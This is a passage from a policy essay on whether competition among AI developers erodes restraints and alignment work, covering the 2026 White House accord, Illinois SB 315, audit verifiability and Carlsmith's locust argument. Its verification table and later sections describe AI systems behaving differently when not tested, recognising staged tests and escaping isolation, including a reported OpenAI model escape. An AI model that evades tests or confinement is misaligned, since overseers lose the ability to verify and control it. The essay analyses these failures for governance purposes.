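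In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investment is likely to end badly. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that already pays for evaluators loses nothing from a rule that requires them, while its rivals take on a new expense.

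### The accord and the Illinois law

The US government's first response was a voluntary agreement, described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check it again, and reports to an independent committee of its board.

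Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord also leaves out some large companies. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

By 3 December, the signatories had set themselves deadlines that nobody can enforce. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

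Illinois went further when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. California and New York already had laws about safety and reporting, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the significant new requirement, because earlier rules mostly rely on developers' own accounts of what they do. Illinois will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*.

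In December 2026 the Illinois law was still weeks from taking effect, and its first compulsory audits were more than a year away. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state requirements for third-party audits, which might stop other states from copying Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed a revision on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

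In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wanted speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

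The main difficulty with this approach is getting everyone to take part. If nine of ten developers accept a rule that lowers the value of their systems by 15 percent, the tenth gains an advantage. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which may help them contain an accident but doesn't oblige either of them to give up anything to prevent one.

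### What an inspector can check

A law changes competition only if somebody can tell who is breaking it. Restraints have a large advantage here.

| Requirement | What an inspector can check | How a developer could pass and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Whether the machine can reach the internet | The AI finds a connection that nobody tested |
| Human approval | Records of who approved each action | People approve without reading |
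| Alignment work | Staff, computing power and training methods | The work doesn't produce good goals |
| Good goals | The system's behaviour in tests | It behaves differently when the stakes are real |

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every payment an AI makes, and a bank lets 1 percent through without approval. An inspector who examines 300 payments at random has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

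chance of finding at least one violation, as long as the bank keeps honest records. No sample of past payments would show how the AI would behave if it could take over the bank's accounts, because it has never had the opportunity. An inspector can stage such an opportunity, but a capable system might recognise the test.

These checks show that a restraint exists, but not that it works. An isolated system may still find a way out, as an OpenAI research model did in September 2026, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the request. An inspector can test whether people catch dangerous requests by planting some among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A regulator could set a minimum share of the planted requests that people must stop. It is hard to think of an equally direct measure of an AI's goals.

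Embedded evaluators would narrow the gap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it describes. An evaluator who sits in on training can see whether the company skipped a stage or ignored a worrying result, which no buyer could find out. But this verifies only that the company did the alignment work, and it could follow every step of a method that doesn't succeed.

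Written reports are even weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk assessments but can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and a separate policy of its own. He also worries that audits will have no real consequences.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic shows how hard it would be to stop a model because of its goals. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.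 An official might manage this for a model that had already tried to escape, but would have very little evidence against one that had behaved well in every test.

Enforceable rules may therefore protect restraints from competition without protecting alignment. Suppose a market has *r* = 30, *a* = 20 and *t* = 10, so competition removes both precautions. If a law makes every developer keep human approval, and inspectors enforce it, complying puts no developer at a disadvantage. The burden of alignment is still twice what a developer can bear alone. Someone who accepts the loosening argument would then recommend relying on the one precaution that the law doesn't protect.

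A limit on the pace of AI development could help alignment without anyone having to inspect an AI's goals. If the law made every developer wait 90 days between finishing one model and training the next, a careful developer could spend that time on alignment without falling behind its rivals. But the rule wouldn't require alignment work, and other developers could spend the 90 days on advertising.

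### Use both precautions

Some people conclude that both restraints and alignment are worth keeping, because they can fail for different reasons. Requiring approval may stop an AI with slightly wrong goals from doing harm, and an AI with good intentions may do no harm even when a person approves its request carelessly. This conclusion doesn't depend on which precaution competition would erode faster.

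Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended a similar sequence in 2015. For the medium term, they favoured regulation, confinement, oracles, motivational weaknesses and merging with machines (enhancing people so that they can keep up with AI). For the long term, they favoured value learning and AGIs modelled on the human mind. Restraints would protect people while AI is weak enough to restrain, and researchers would use that time to find out how to give stronger systems good goals. Because the plan includes regulation, it doesn't assume that developers will keep the restraints voluntarily.

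This is a sensible order if Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that more autonomous machines will leave people fewer chances to intervene. But somebody has to decide when the goals are good enough to do without the restraints, and a company in a race has a reason to decide early. The decision may also be hard to reverse, since Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGIs to become harder to replace as they take over more decisions.

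Using both also helps less if the same pressure weakens both. Suppose restraints have a 10 percent chance of failing and alignment a 20 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 2 percent. Now suppose that a severe race, which has a one in five chance of happening, causes most of the failures. During the race, restraints fail half the time and alignment fails 80 percent of the time. Without it, restraints never fail and alignment fails 5 percent of the time. The separate risks are still 10 and 20 percent, but the chance that both fail is now

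0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 percent,

or four times as high.

The symmetry objection is a reason to expect this kind of connection. A second precaution still helps, since 8 percent is better than 10 or 20. It would help more if it didn't depend on the same company's willingness to fall behind, for example if a regulator enforced the restraint while the company worked on the goals.

A developer also has to be able to afford both at once, so *r* + *a* must not exceed *t*.

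### Expect neither to last

Pessimists argue that if competition lasts long enough, developers will drop any practice that doesn't help them win. A careful company may survive one round because it has loyal customers or a technical lead. But rivals can copy its technology, customers can leave, and the company has to make the same sacrifice again with the next model. The LessWrong commenter who called alignment structurally impossible under competition held an extreme version of this view.

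The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version of the worry in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He separates the ordinary alignment tax, which comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at good goals, from a tax that comes from the goals themselves. An AI that refuses to lie may lose a sale to one that lies well, even if teaching it honesty took no extra work. Research can eliminate the first tax without reducing the second, so a person can expect good goals to lose out even if researchers solve every technical problem of alignment.

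Carlsmith discusses a standard reply, which Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources, and then use those resources for something better. If its rival wants to turn the universe into paperclips, both can build the same factories and defences, and they differ only in how they use the resources they gain.

His counterexample is a value system he compares to locusts, whose only goal is to grow and consume as fast as possible. The locusts might burn nearly all of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, could copy that strategy. If both sides start from the same place and whoever arrives first keeps what they find, being 1 percent faster is enough to take almost everything.

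Carlsmith also distinguishes locusts, which value racing itself, from countries in an arms race, which would all be better off with fewer weapons. The countries' problem has a solution in principle, because they all want an agreement. Today's AI companies look much more like the countries. Amodei and Altman have both said publicly that the industry should slow down, so the case for expecting their companies to erode every precaution depends on agreements failing, not on the companies wanting to race.

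He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like values, even though those limits could become oppressive. One reader of the talk was less worried. He put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that ignoring the locusts altogether would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's value. Neither figure rests on much evidence, but the disagreement is important because a good agent doesn't need to win every competition if it can hold what it already has.

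Supporting the pessimistic conclusion about AI companies would require showing that both costs stay above *t* for a long time, whatever researchers and governments do. The speed of the erosion also matters. Suppose careful developers begin with 90 percent of the market. If careless ones grow 5 percent faster each year, they will take 45 years to reach half the market, compared with a little over eight if they grow 30 percent faster. Forty-five years might be long enough to pass a treaty or find a cheaper way to align AI.

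Good evidence would show that companies that took expensive precautions lost customers, investment or staff as a result, compared with similar companies that didn't. The public record doesn't show this. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, yet Karpf describes the company as winning. If both are right, a leading company can make some sacrifices without losing its place. But Amodei is describing his own company, and Anthropic might never have faced a sacrifice large enough to test the theory.

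If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the pessimists need much less evidence, because they only have to show that some capable developer will eventually skip the precautions.

### Doubt that competition is so severe

Another answer is that people have exaggerated the competitive disadvantage of prioritizing safety. The 2023 essay that predicted a "cosy and slow oligopoly" in AI argued this before the recent race, and part of its argument has held up better than that prediction.

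According to the essay, capability has several dimensions, so a developer can't simply turn it up or down. Training such as RLHF narrows the range of text that a language model produces, and that narrowing made the models worth buying. Customers often give up some range in return for reliability, and the same is true of physical machines. No one would buy a warehouse robot that breaks more goods than it moves, however capable it is.

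Some limits therefore don't reduce the product's value, and some even raise it. Others remove abilities that nobody wants to buy, such as planning billions of years ahead. One reader objected that longer planning is valuable from minutes up to years, so developers may keep extending it because each extension is profitable. Their AIs may never plan a billion years ahead, but planning a few years ahead could be enough to make them dangerous. Another reader pointed out that even an AI that planned three months ahead might see people as a threat to its plan.

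The essay argues that large companies with few rivals can bear moderate costs, and cites as evidence the number of models that were finished but unreleased in early 2023. A company under extreme pressure would have sold them at once. Governments could also require safety measures, as they do in nuclear power, where the rules have sometimes slowed the whole industry. The AI race has become much faster since early 2023, so companies probably have less slack now. But the training pauses at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that they still have some.

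Competition can sometimes reward precautions directly. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few had done so, the other companies almost always took more interest in that practice. He calls the wider effect a race to the top. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He adds that a race to the top is not worthwhile if the company has to race towards superintelligence to lead it and its best practices are still inadequate.

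Recruits are also more likely to be impressed by what they can see. They can read about a company's evaluators, its release policy or the limits it puts on its models, but they can't tell from outside whether those models have good goals. A race to the top might therefore strengthen restraints as much as alignment.

The main problem with doubting that competition is severe is that even weaker competition may rule out the precautions that matter most. Companies that can absorb a 10 percent loss will keep cheap filters, spending caps and training against rude answers, but they won't necessarily accept a two-year delay to make sure that a very powerful system is safe.

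Mild competition leaves restraints in place too, so anyone who takes this view also has to give up much of the original case for relying on goals. Operators would have to loosen only the expensive restraints, such as human approval of every trade. Anyone who still prefers goals to cheap restraints needs a different reason, such as Vinge's argument that a superintelligence would escape any confinement.
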